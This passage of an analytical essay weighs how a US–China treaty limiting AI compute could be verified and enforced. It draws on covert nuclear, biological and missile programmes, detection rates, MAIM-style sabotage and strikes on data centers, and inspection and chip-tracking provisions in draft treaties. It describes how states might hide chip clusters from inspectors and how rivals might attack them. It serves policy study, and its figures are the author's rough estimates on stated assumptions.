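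| Programme | Cost or scale | How it came to light | Years until exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States, from 1942 | $2 billion, or about $36 billion today | Soviet spies | 0 | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union, from about 1973 | Tens of thousands of staff | Defector, 1989 | 16 | Protests and negotiated visits |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet Union, from about 1979 | One very large radar station | American satellites, 1983 | 4 | Protests; Moscow dismantled it |
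| Banned cruise missile, Russia, tests from about 2008 | Several battalions | American intelligence, public in 2014 | 6 | Minor sanctions; end of the treaty in 2019 |
| Uranium enrichment, Iraq, from about 1982 | Up to $10 billion | Inspectors after the 1991 war | 9 | Forced dismantling and sanctions |
| Reactor, Syria, from about 2001 | No reliable figure | Israeli intelligence, 2007 | 6 | Israel bombed it |
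| Plutonium, North Korea, from about 1989 | $1–3 billion for all nuclear weapons work | Inspectors' samples, 1992 | 3 | A deal, then a bomb and heavy sanctions |
| Centrifuges, Libya, from about 1997 | $100–200 million | Intelligence and a seized shipment, 2003 | 6 | Libya gave up the programme |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran, from about 2006 | Room for 3,000 centrifuges | Western intelligence, public in 2009 | 3 | Sanctions, then American bombing in 2025 |

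### Great powers that cheated anyway

The Manhattan Project cost less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War. In today's money, the project cost nearly three times the earlier estimate for hiding 100,000 H100e. About 125,000 people worked on it at its peak, yet Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. But Soviet intelligence had a British report on the bomb's feasibility by late 1941, before the US Army took over the American work, and at least four people at Los Alamos later passed it secrets. A government that can hide a project from its own public may still fail to hide it from its main rival, which is the party that matters under a treaty.

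The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned germ weapons but gave nobody a right to inspect. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its work under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and it faced no penalty when the United States accused it the following year of breaking the treaty. Western governments learned the programme's real size only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

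President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001), the United States, Britain and Russia then set up a three-way process to bring Russia back into compliance. It led to some visits, but Russia never opened its military laboratories.

These two cases allow a rough check on the invented figure used earlier for leaks, a 0.1% chance each year that any one person exposes a project. Los Alamos employed a few thousand people for a little over two years and had four known spies, which is roughly 0.05–0.1% per person per year. In the Soviet case, perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 people worked for 16 years before one of them exposed the whole programme, a rate hundreds of times lower. Most Soviet staff knew little about the wider programme, and few could contact a foreigner safely. A covert AI project with 500 staff would face a yearly risk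 of 22–39% at the Los Alamos rate and about 0.1% at the Soviet one. A Chinese project would probably fall somewhere in this very wide range.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. It can hardly have hoped to hide the radar, whose scale its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later compared to that of the Egyptian pyramids. According to later Soviet accounts, planners chose the site because a lawful one in the far north would have cost more and taken longer. So cost did matter to a superpower, but here it was a reason to break a treaty, even though detection was nearly certain.

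American satellites spotted the radar in July 1983. That October, President Reagan's national security adviser sent him a senator's article on the implications of Soviet cheating, with a covering memo titled *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?* (Clark, 1983). The United States protested for six years and eventually made a treaty on long-range weapons conditional on the radar's removal. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated.

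Russia, by contrast, developed a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and had it in service by the time the United States left the treaty in 2019. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Its inspections stopped in 2001, and American officials say Russia was testing the missile by 2008. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013, accused Russia publicly in 2014 and restricted trade with two Russian companies in 2017.

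Schneider (2026), of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls the Soviet and Russian record on arms control very bad. He suggests that Russia may have used the absence of inspections since March 2020 to load extra warheads onto its missiles. Baker (2023) is less critical, writing in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Washington and Moscow mostly complied with their nuclear arms treaties, and that neither is widely thought to have kept far more long-range weapons than it was allowed.

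Differences in inspection help reconcile the two views. The largest violation was of a treaty without inspections, and the missile tests came after inspections had ended. Compliance was best under the treaties on long-range weapons, under which each side regularly counted the other's missiles. This is some evidence that a high risk of discovery restrains great powers. Krasnoyarsk is the exception, since the Soviet Union went ahead even though discovery was almost certain.

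### Smaller states that paid anyway

Iraq is the clearest evidence against relying on cost as a deterrent. Its enrichment programme cost up to $10 billion over about a decade, roughly what the country earned from oil in one year of the late 1980s. That is $25–30 billion in today's money, about twice the $13 billion estimated for a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e. Judged by their military budgets, Iran and North Korea seemed unable to afford such a cluster, but Saddam Hussein's government spent more than that on a project it considered vital, during and just after a ruinous war with Iran.

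Part of Iraq's nuclear programme used electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had dropped after the Manhattan Project because it was so expensive. Iraq could make much of the equipment itself and avoid the exports that foreign governments watched most closely. It paid heavily for this concealment and came close to building a bomb. A state hiding an AI programme has no similar fallback, because even China probably couldn't build a covert factory for frontier chips.

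North Korea spent much less on its nuclear weapons, between $1 billion and $3 billion over several decades by South Korean estimates, or at most a tenth of its annual economic output. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100e would cost about $1.3 billion, so the North Korean case is directly relevant to treaties with a cap low enough to make a cluster of that size a serious violation. It has little relevance to a hidden gigawatt-scale data center, because none of the smaller states in the table spent anything near $107 billion on a secret weapon.

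Libya's obstacle was a lack of technical skill. The government bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but never got an enrichment plant working. A rich state with few AI researchers could have the same problem even after acquiring chips.

The largest cost of Iran's nuclear programme came from other countries' response to it. Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour estimated in 2013 that the programme had cost Iran more than $100 billion in lost oil revenue and foreign investment. That is about the price of a hidden gigawatt of data center capacity, although Iran never had to raise the money in advance. Sanctions brought Iran to negotiate but did not end its interest in enrichment. It accepted limits in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, then went back to higher enrichment after the United States abandoned the deal in 2018.

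### Who gets bombed and who gets a protest

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or persuaded Saddam Hussein to pursue one seriously and in secret. After the 1991 war, inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme while the Security Council kept the country under sanctions. In 2007 Israel destroyed Syria's reactor before it began operating. Syria did not retaliate, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded years later that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

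Fordow, built inside a mountain near Qom, took longer to reach that point. The American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, days after Iran had hurriedly told the IAEA about it. The 2015 deal stopped enrichment there, and Iran resumed it in 2019. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later American aircraft dropped twelve of America's largest conventional bombs on Fordow. Iran kept inspectors out of the plant for the rest of the year, so the strike also left other countries much less able to tell what remained. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

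Great powers faced protests, stalled negotiations, trade restrictions on a couple of firms and, in one case, the end of the treaty as punishment, but nobody bombed a Soviet laboratory or a Russian missile factory.

A state's ability to retaliate, more than its wealth, helps explain why it escapes punishment. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor but held back, largely because the North, though poor, could have devastated Seoul with conventional weapons. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could easily afford a hidden cluster, but by that standard they would be among the easiest states to punish. They depend on the United States for much of their defence and have no nuclear weapons.

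Friendship with the United States also affects punishment. Inspectors found undeclared nuclear experiments in South Korea and Egypt, both close American partners, and neither faced sanctions. The experiments were small, so leniency was easy to justify, but a Gulf monarchy hiding an AI cluster would probably hope for the same treatment.

Punishment has also depended only loosely on guilt. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. Libya gave up its programme the same year and won relief from sanctions, but in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has pointed to Libya as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. The threat of attack gives a state less reason to comply if it expects to be attacked even when it does.

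### Programmes missing from the record

The table contains only programmes that somebody discovered. Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear programmes remain secret: a bomb brings deterrence and prestige only if others know about it, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. In 1993, for example, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had secretly built six bombs and dismantled them.

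The point about prestige is weaker for AI, because a government could use a hidden cluster for cyberattacks, weapons research or building better AI without announcing it. Undiscovered AI projects might therefore be more common than undiscovered bomb programmes.

States that never tried are missing as well. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as non-nuclear states: the five in the table, South Korea and Yugoslavia. About 185 countries belong to the treaty on those terms. Cost or fear of punishment may have deterred some of the others, but many probably never wanted a bomb. The cases show that high costs and likely punishment don't deter every government, but we can't use them to estimate how many governments were deterred.

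Even with those gaps, the table gives a rough idea of how quickly secret programmes are discovered. The eight programmes that broke treaties stayed secret for 53 years in total, which is one exposure per 6.6 years of secrecy, or about 15% a year. At that rate, other countries would have a 28% chance of finding a project within two years, the period in which Parshall thinks inspectors should find a hidden cluster. The chance of discovery would take seven years to pass the 66% needed to deter the great power in the earlier example. The rate is about 12% a year for the three Soviet and Russian cases and 19% for the five smaller states, though with so few cases, one more long-hidden programme would change either figure considerably.

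These detection rates are too high for the periods they cover because they leave out programmes that were never discovered. They may be too low for a large AI cluster today, since satellites have improved and a cluster of 100,000 H100e needs as much power as a small city. A cluster of 1,000 H100e needs far less power, so the rates give less reason for confidence that it would be found.

The discoveries came mostly from spies, defectors and satellites. North Korea was the only case in which IAEA inspectors made the first breakthrough, when samples showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In Iraq, inspectors had been visiting buildings next to the secret programme without noticing it. Baker explains that the inspection agreements of the time focused on declared sites, partly because negotiators thought wider access was politically unacceptable and expected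 intelligence agencies to catch anything hidden.

After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated Additional Protocols, which give inspectors access to many more places at 24 hours' notice. Baker finds no known major failure under them, but notes that only Iran has clearly tested them. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, observes that politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has.

### What happens after detection

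Before most of these programmes began, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Iklé, who later ran the US government's arms control agency, made the case to a wider audience in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

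In Roberts's account of that argument, a state planning to cheat asks whether it can discourage, get round or absorb the response. Iklé expected public outrage to fade quickly, because "memory is so short". He thought economic and political sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country would struggle to keep the sanctions up when it had other business with the violator.

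Iklé then divided military responses into two types. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have held without the treaty, for example by building the weapons it had given up. These deter poorly because a cheater gains if nobody notices and otherwise ends up no worse off than without a treaty, which Iklé summarised as "heads you lose, tails we're even". With punitive measures, the injured country spends and builds enough to leave the violator worse off than before. These deter better, but the injured country has to accept the expense and a more dangerous arms race.

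In the earlier model, a purely restorative response puts the loss L near zero. This raises the chance of detection needed to deter a great power from 66% to 99%, which almost no inspection system could achieve.

Later cases involving great powers fit Iklé's pessimism fairly well. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout the Krasnoyarsk dispute and left it only in 2002, for other reasons. It left the INF Treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. An AI project would need much less time than that, since even a fairly small cluster could finish a very large training run in two years.

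Iklé was too pessimistic about smaller states. He did not foresee how far the Security Council would go against Iraq, or how many specialised bodies would be created to deal with violations. But Roberts warns that countries seldom punish cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the NPT, for example, took little interest in North Korea, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq. Several allies also distrusted American evidence, and Roberts suspects that some found it more convenient to dispute it than to act on it. A secret attempt at superintelligence might unite more countries if they believed it was dangerous, since the danger would not be limited to one region.

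The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) asks similar questions about the Krasnoyarsk, Iraqi and North Korean cases, including whether each violator expected no response or one it was willing to accept. The second possibility is more troubling for treaty designers, because better inspections would not address it.

### Sabotage and strikes against an AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a proposal for AI that would supply the response Iklé found lacking. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear stand-off. Rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers if those failed.

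Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens the AI project as well as its owner. A successful attack would take away what the cheater hoped to gain, so the threat could deter without hurting the whole country. But the attack has to come in time, which requires finding the cluster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a standoff stays stable only if rivals can see each other's AI projects clearly and can reach them. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but either could change. A hidden cluster is the hardest case for MAIM because sabotage depends on warning, which secrecy removes.

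The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. The attack did not start a war, and Iran replaced the machines within months. A covert AI project short of chips would recover more slowly, but a cyberattack might damage software or cooling and leave most of the chips usable.

American analysts have begun to discuss harsher measures against China. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considers how the two countries might compete over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. It recommends that Washington rehearse how it might prevent a Chinese AGI and at what point it would act. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes its passages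 on infiltration, cyberattack and conventional bombing of data centers.

Stokes is writing about a race without a treaty, and he recommends preparation. Still, if Washington is willing to think about striking a lawful Chinese data center, it might well consider striking an unlawful one. Stokes also warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment, so leaders might have to decide whether to attack without knowing if they were years early or already too late.

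Data centers are vulnerable to attack. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. The strikes broke structures and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Iran could not have reached Amazon's sites in Virginia so easily. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that American and Chinese data centers are mostly at home, where only the most aggressive attacks could reach them.

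Such an attack would mean bombing a nuclear power's territory. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned in response to Stokes that it could start a war between two nuclear-armed states. American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before China had the bomb, and President Johnson decided against it even though China could have done far less in return than it could today.

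Supporters can answer that lesser measures would come first. Stokes suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and Stuxnet is some evidence for that, although its target had no nuclear weapons. Leaders who believed that a rival's superintelligence would kill everyone might also accept a greater risk of war than they would over an ordinary weapon. But the threat has to be credible before the crisis, while leaders are still deciding whether to cheat, and no nuclear power's past behaviour gives them much reason to believe it.

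### Whether losing the treaty is punishment enough

A government that caught its rival with a hidden cluster might be able to impose a heavy penalty without bombing it. The government could end the treaty and resume building, and the cheater would lose whatever protection the treaty had given it.

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is the best evidence for this. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on long-range weapons more than it wanted the radar, so the threat of losing that treaty eventually worked. Russia, however, seems to have wanted its banned missile more than it wanted the INF Treaty. It had complained since the mid-2000s that the treaty banned it from having weapons that neighbours such as China could build. Losing the treaty still had consequences for Russia. The United States tested a previously banned missile within three weeks of withdrawing in August 2019, and in 2024 it took a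 launcher for such missiles to the Philippines.

The collapse of an AI treaty could hurt China badly, because the United States has several times as much AI computing and could expect to win a race to build more. Collapse would come close to Iklé's punitive response, since China could end up further behind than if it had complied. A Chinese threat to end the treaty would worry the United States less. If American leaders cheated and the treaty collapsed, they would lose the limits on a smaller competitor, but their own companies would be free to build again.

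If both governments had signed because they feared superintelligence, they would both fear renewed competition, which would make it a heavy penalty but also a harder one to impose. The injured government would have to restart a race it thought might kill its own people. A rival that expected it to hesitate could keep the hidden cluster and wait for the protests to fade.

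## What each view implies for the design of a treaty

Every inspection a government accepts also reveals some of its secrets to a rival, so the negotiators of an AI treaty could not ask for everything. Their priorities would depend on what they thought stops a government from hiding a cluster.

### If cost deters only smaller states

A drafter who thought cost deters only smaller states would write two sets of rules. Export controls and chip tracking would keep a hidden cluster expensive for smaller states. The United States and China could afford one anyway, so they would need to inspect each other closely.

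The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, already contains the export controls. Members would refuse by default to sell AI chips to any country outside the agreement. Sales between members would normally go ahead, with monitors tracking the chips. The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter, because chips wear out within years while a factory keeps producing them. Transferring this equipment even between members would require American and Chinese consent, since a country could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and leave.

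Controls that rely on the cost of hiding data centers would do little under a low cap like MIRI's, because even a poor state could afford a cluster large enough to break it. Drafters who rely on such controls would have to set a high cap or have smaller states inspected as well.

Nuclear verification offers a model for each set of rules. Panda and his co-author James McKeon distinguish the IAEA's checks inside a country, which look for civilian nuclear material going missing, from the checks that rival states negotiate for each other's weapons. They think that writers on AI often conflate the two. A two-tier treaty would use checks like the IAEA's for smaller states, while the United States and China would negotiate checks on each other, as in arms control.

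### The resentment that unequal duties cause

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the benefits and drawbacks of a two-tier design. It lets the five states that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. All other members must forgo nuclear weapons and open their nuclear material to inspection, while the five choose which of their civilian sites inspectors may visit.

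India has always refused to sign the NPT, calling it discriminatory. Resentment of the treaty's unequal duties has also limited inspections in countries that did join. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has not adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Egypt has not adopted it either, citing Israel's absence from the treaty. Still, the NPT has 191 parties and was extended indefinitely in 1995. Its unequal duties didn't keep most countries out, but they made it harder to tighten the rules later.

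An AI treaty built on the cost view would reverse the NPT's arrangement by inspecting the great powers most closely. Smaller states would have less reason to object to inspections, but more reason to object to how chips and votes are allocated. The MIRI draft sets the same cap on training for everyone, which is fairer than the NPT. But the United States and China would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, and they could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent.

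Plan A has a similar imbalance. *Introducing Plan A* describes the other countries as observers with almost no vote, who would follow the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Scott Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. That seems too dismissive, because the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan control parts of the chip supply that the plan depends on, and their governments could demand more. Taiwan also poses a diplomatic problem, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for its nuclear program. Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

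Tying duties to the number of chips a state holds might cause less offence. The nuclear agency already does something similar by letting countries with very little nuclear material sign a protocol that suspends most routine inspections. An AI treaty could apply its full checks to any state with more than, say, 100,000 H100e. The United States, China and any Gulf state that built on a large scale would all be above that line. But a state that hid its chips would look like a state that had few. The agency had the same problem and tightened its protocol in 2005.

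### If chips and scale limit great powers

A drafter who thought chips were the real constraint would want to count them early. Under the MIRI draft, each member would have 120 days to register every cluster above the legal size, giving its location, the type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. The member would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any movement of chips 14 days ahead.

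Scher and colleagues also consider a staged count, in which states would have 10 days to declare sites above 100,000 H100e and another 30 days to declare those above 10,000. Inspectors would not have to search for everything at once, but states would have longer to hide their smaller clusters. The inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and setting up cameras to make sure that none leave.

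Even a quick count would miss chips that disappeared before the treaty took effect. In its estimate of what China could hide, the AI Futures Project assumes that diversion starts a year before the deal. Good records therefore have to exist before negotiations begin. Scher and colleagues list steps governments could take now, such as tracking chips, studying smuggling routes and sharing the locations of large data centers. They think large secret government sites probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments realise what is at stake.

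The next priority is to stop a hidden stock from growing, which means watching the factories. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a good precedent. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

An AI chip fits in a pocket and its function isn't obvious from its appearance, so inspectors at a plant's gate would not be enough. Under the MIRI draft, monitors would start inside the plants that make processors and memory, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and assembly until they are installed at a declared site. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth.

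A drafter would also want to restrict research, to limit what a small hidden stock can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 10,000 H100e could do what once took 270,000. If methods improved by only 50% a year, as Parshall assumes for a strict treaty, the same stock could do what once took about 34,000. The draft would ban research into much more efficient training, into training spread over many undeclared sites, and into better AI chips.

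A sudden discovery is harder to plan for. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that such leaps have rarely come from work done with far less computing power than the leaders had. In 2029 under Plan A, lawful projects have 200 times as many chips as the covert one. To catch up, the covert project would need nearly three discoveries as large as the transformer, all unknown to its rivals. Under MIRI's draft, lawful projects would have no such lead.

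### Whether lawful computing power should grow or shrink

Plan A lets declared computing power keep growing, so any hidden cluster becomes a shrinking share of the total. Other proposals would limit computing power or dismantle it. The table compares these approaches for a hidden cluster of 500,000 H100e, assuming China keeps its 2025 share of about 14% of declared chips.

| Declared chips worldwide | Hidden cluster as a share of them | China's declared chips |
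|---|---|---|
| 400 million H100e | 0.1% | 56 million |
| 200 million H100e (Plan A in 2029) | 0.25% | 28 million |
| 20 million H100e | 2.5% | 2.8 million |
| 2 million H100e | 25% | 280,000 |
| None | No lawful rival | None |

As the declared stock grows, a hidden cluster matters less, but the declared chips become more dangerous. A Chinese government that expelled the inspectors in 2029 and seized its own data centers would have 56 times as much computing power as the hidden cluster. The American government could seize several times as much as China. The risk of such an open violation, called a breakout, is the main objection to letting lawful computing power grow, and it is the reason for Davidson's warning about dry tinder.

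Scher and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their draft, which leaves existing chips in use. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues keep the chips because people benefit from running today's AI on them, and they rely on monitoring and the production cap to prevent a breakout. They would also gather the chips into fewer places, where they are easier to watch and, in a crisis, to destroy.

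Plan A safeguards the treaty by putting each side's chips at risk. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, the newest computers would sit on territory that the other side can reach, so a government that broke out of the treaty would lose the advantage it sought. Either country could destroy the other's chips if it accepted losing its own.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan and doubts that either government would agree to this. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. In the scenario, a disagreement over a new training method ends with the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other by phone. A country whose economy depended less on AI could also use the threat for gains unrelated to safety. Experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can show that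 a rival has launched missiles.

In a reply, the project team says it debated how much structure to impose, and argues that open research combined with mutual vulnerability would already improve on the present situation. The team would welcome a better procedure. This is a reasonable defence of an unfinished plan, but it does not solve the problem of the missing warning signal.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Some of Plan A's defenders accept that this variant would be easier to enforce, although inspectors would have to find smaller clusters.

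If great powers are short of chips for secret projects, letting the declared stock grow is the natural choice, because it makes that shortage worse. But this works only while the treaty lasts. *Introducing Plan A* treats collapse as the biggest risk of moving slowly, and cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026. If Plan A collapsed after several years, both countries would resume the race with far more computing power than when they signed. A drafter who expected the agreement to be short-lived should prefer a smaller declared stock.

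### If the risk of being caught matters most

A drafter who held this view would focus less on making cheating expensive and more on exposing it. The MIRI draft would let a member with credible evidence request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, which is far too few for random searches but enough to follow up good leads.

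The voting rule is a serious flaw. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of their own sites. Smaller states would have no veto, so challenge inspections would be strongest against the countries that are already easiest to pressure.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. But no country had requested one by 2025, which suggests that governments are reluctant to make the accusation a request implies. An AI treaty could fix a yearly number of visits that each great power must accept without a vote, so that requests became routine.

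The draft gives strong protection to whistleblowers, including employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, and to their families. It cancels any secrecy contract that would stop them from reporting a violation. Members would offer them asylum and help them travel safely. This matters most for someone in China, who would have little hope of protection at home. The draft doesn't provide for payments, because governments might see them as bribes for their citizens to betray the country.

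American and Chinese officials would also interview people who had worked on restricted research, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. However, the draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and a witness who knew about a covert project would be unlikely to mention it in front of one of that government's officials.

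*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence as three of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. The other three use security features in the chips or devices attached to the chips, and a determined state could probably get round these until researchers solve several technical problems. The three methods that rely on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the people questioned can lie. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's permission, but third countries may find it hard to check the agencies' reports.

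*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Oxford's Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that states can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They would need special monitoring hardware in the data centers and a jointly verified facility that could check the results without exposing secrets. The paper counts human inspectors and access to personnel among the available tools. Satellites and spies can reveal the general shape of a country's AI programme, but not which rules its computers are following. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to start with inspectors and access to personnel, and add the hardware later.

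Detection deters only if a response follows. In the MIRI draft, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The Executive Council can then order closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. These decisions also need consensus, so a great power that broke the treaty could veto its own punishment.

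The draft would still let any member with credible evidence take "protective actions" on its own, from cyber sabotage to military strikes. That member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Enforcement against the United States or China would therefore depend on individual governments being willing to act, which is where past treaties have been weakest.

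Milder, automatic penalties would be more credible. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, suggests closer inspections or suspending access to the other side's markets, with the parties agreeing beforehand on what counts as a serious breach. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that somebody would still have to decide whether missing computing power is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project.

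### How much detection is enough

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, proposed the best-known standard for verification in 1988, when the Senate was considering the INF Treaty. He argued that verification was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and deny the other side the benefit. By this standard, inspectors can miss small violations, and they can take years to find a large one if it would take even longer to become dangerous.

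The yearly chance of detection that a treaty needs therefore depends on how long a violation takes to pay off. Suppose that deterring a great power takes a 66% chance of finding the cluster in time, as in the earlier example. If q is the chance of discovery each year and T is the number of years available, then

q = 1 − (1 − 0.66)^(1/T)

The table applies this to three violations. The last column takes six months off the time available, to allow for a response.

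| Violation | Time until it pays off | Yearly chance needed | With six months to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project under Plan A reaches an intelligence explosion | 10 years or more | 10% | 11% |
| 10,000 H100e repeat the largest training run of 2025 | 3.2 years | 29% | 33% |
| 100,000 H100e repeat the same run | 4 months | 97% | Too late |

Past secret weapons programmes came to light at a rate of about 15% a year. On these assumptions, that rate would be enough for Plan A but not for either violation of a strict cap. A strict treaty must either have much better detection or keep hidden clusters so small that a dangerous run takes many years. Daley similarly points out that if inspectors discover a banned training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

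Nitze's standard still leaves governments to decide what counts as significant and how much risk to accept. Daley illustrates this with the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some inspections were necessary, but each was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

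The choice between three and seven visits made a practical difference. If each visit had a 10% chance of exposing a violation, three visits would have a 27% chance of exposing at least one, seven would have a 52% chance, and the 20 in the MIRI draft would have an 88% chance. But the 10% is invented, and opponents of an agreement can choose a lower figure.

Opponents of the test ban did something similar when they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and critics stressed the ones most favourable to a cheater. Daley expects the same argument over hidden AI training. Fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and sceptics at home then use that doubt to demand more access.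 To slow this cycle, Daley proposes testing methods of evasion against scenarios both sides agree on in advance, and designing monitoring equipment so that the inspected country can check exactly what it reveals.

Panda and McKeon warn against building verification around the worst case. The more dangerous a technology seems, the harder it is for a government to set aside its worst fears, and uncertainty about a rival can push it into harmful decisions. With AI, those fears are mostly about a superintelligence that escapes control and an adversary that reaches a crucial threshold first.

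Scher and colleagues argue that even one superintelligence, built anywhere, could be fatal, so the worst case deserves more weight than it would if cheating meant only a few extra missiles. This is a good reason to ask for strong inspections, but not to reject an agreement because some chance of cheating remains. Even if inspectors had only a 70% chance of catching a covert project, the alternative to the agreement would be an open race in which nobody needed to hide.

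### Whether verification can keep a state in the agreement

Inspectors can show that a government is complying, but Daley acknowledges that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. If a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring, though the one behind might welcome it. Dodge (2026) takes a harsher view of American experience in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, arguing that hostility between countries frustrates arms control and that negotiating does not by itself make them less hostile.

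The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* applies this doubt to China. American models were perhaps eight months ahead, but China led in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else, and its leaders might not believe they needed an invasive treaty to avoid falling behind. The project team replies that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to sign but the United States would have more, because whoever is losing the race has more to gain from a deal. That is plausible, but a treaty requires both countries to be willing to sign at the same time.

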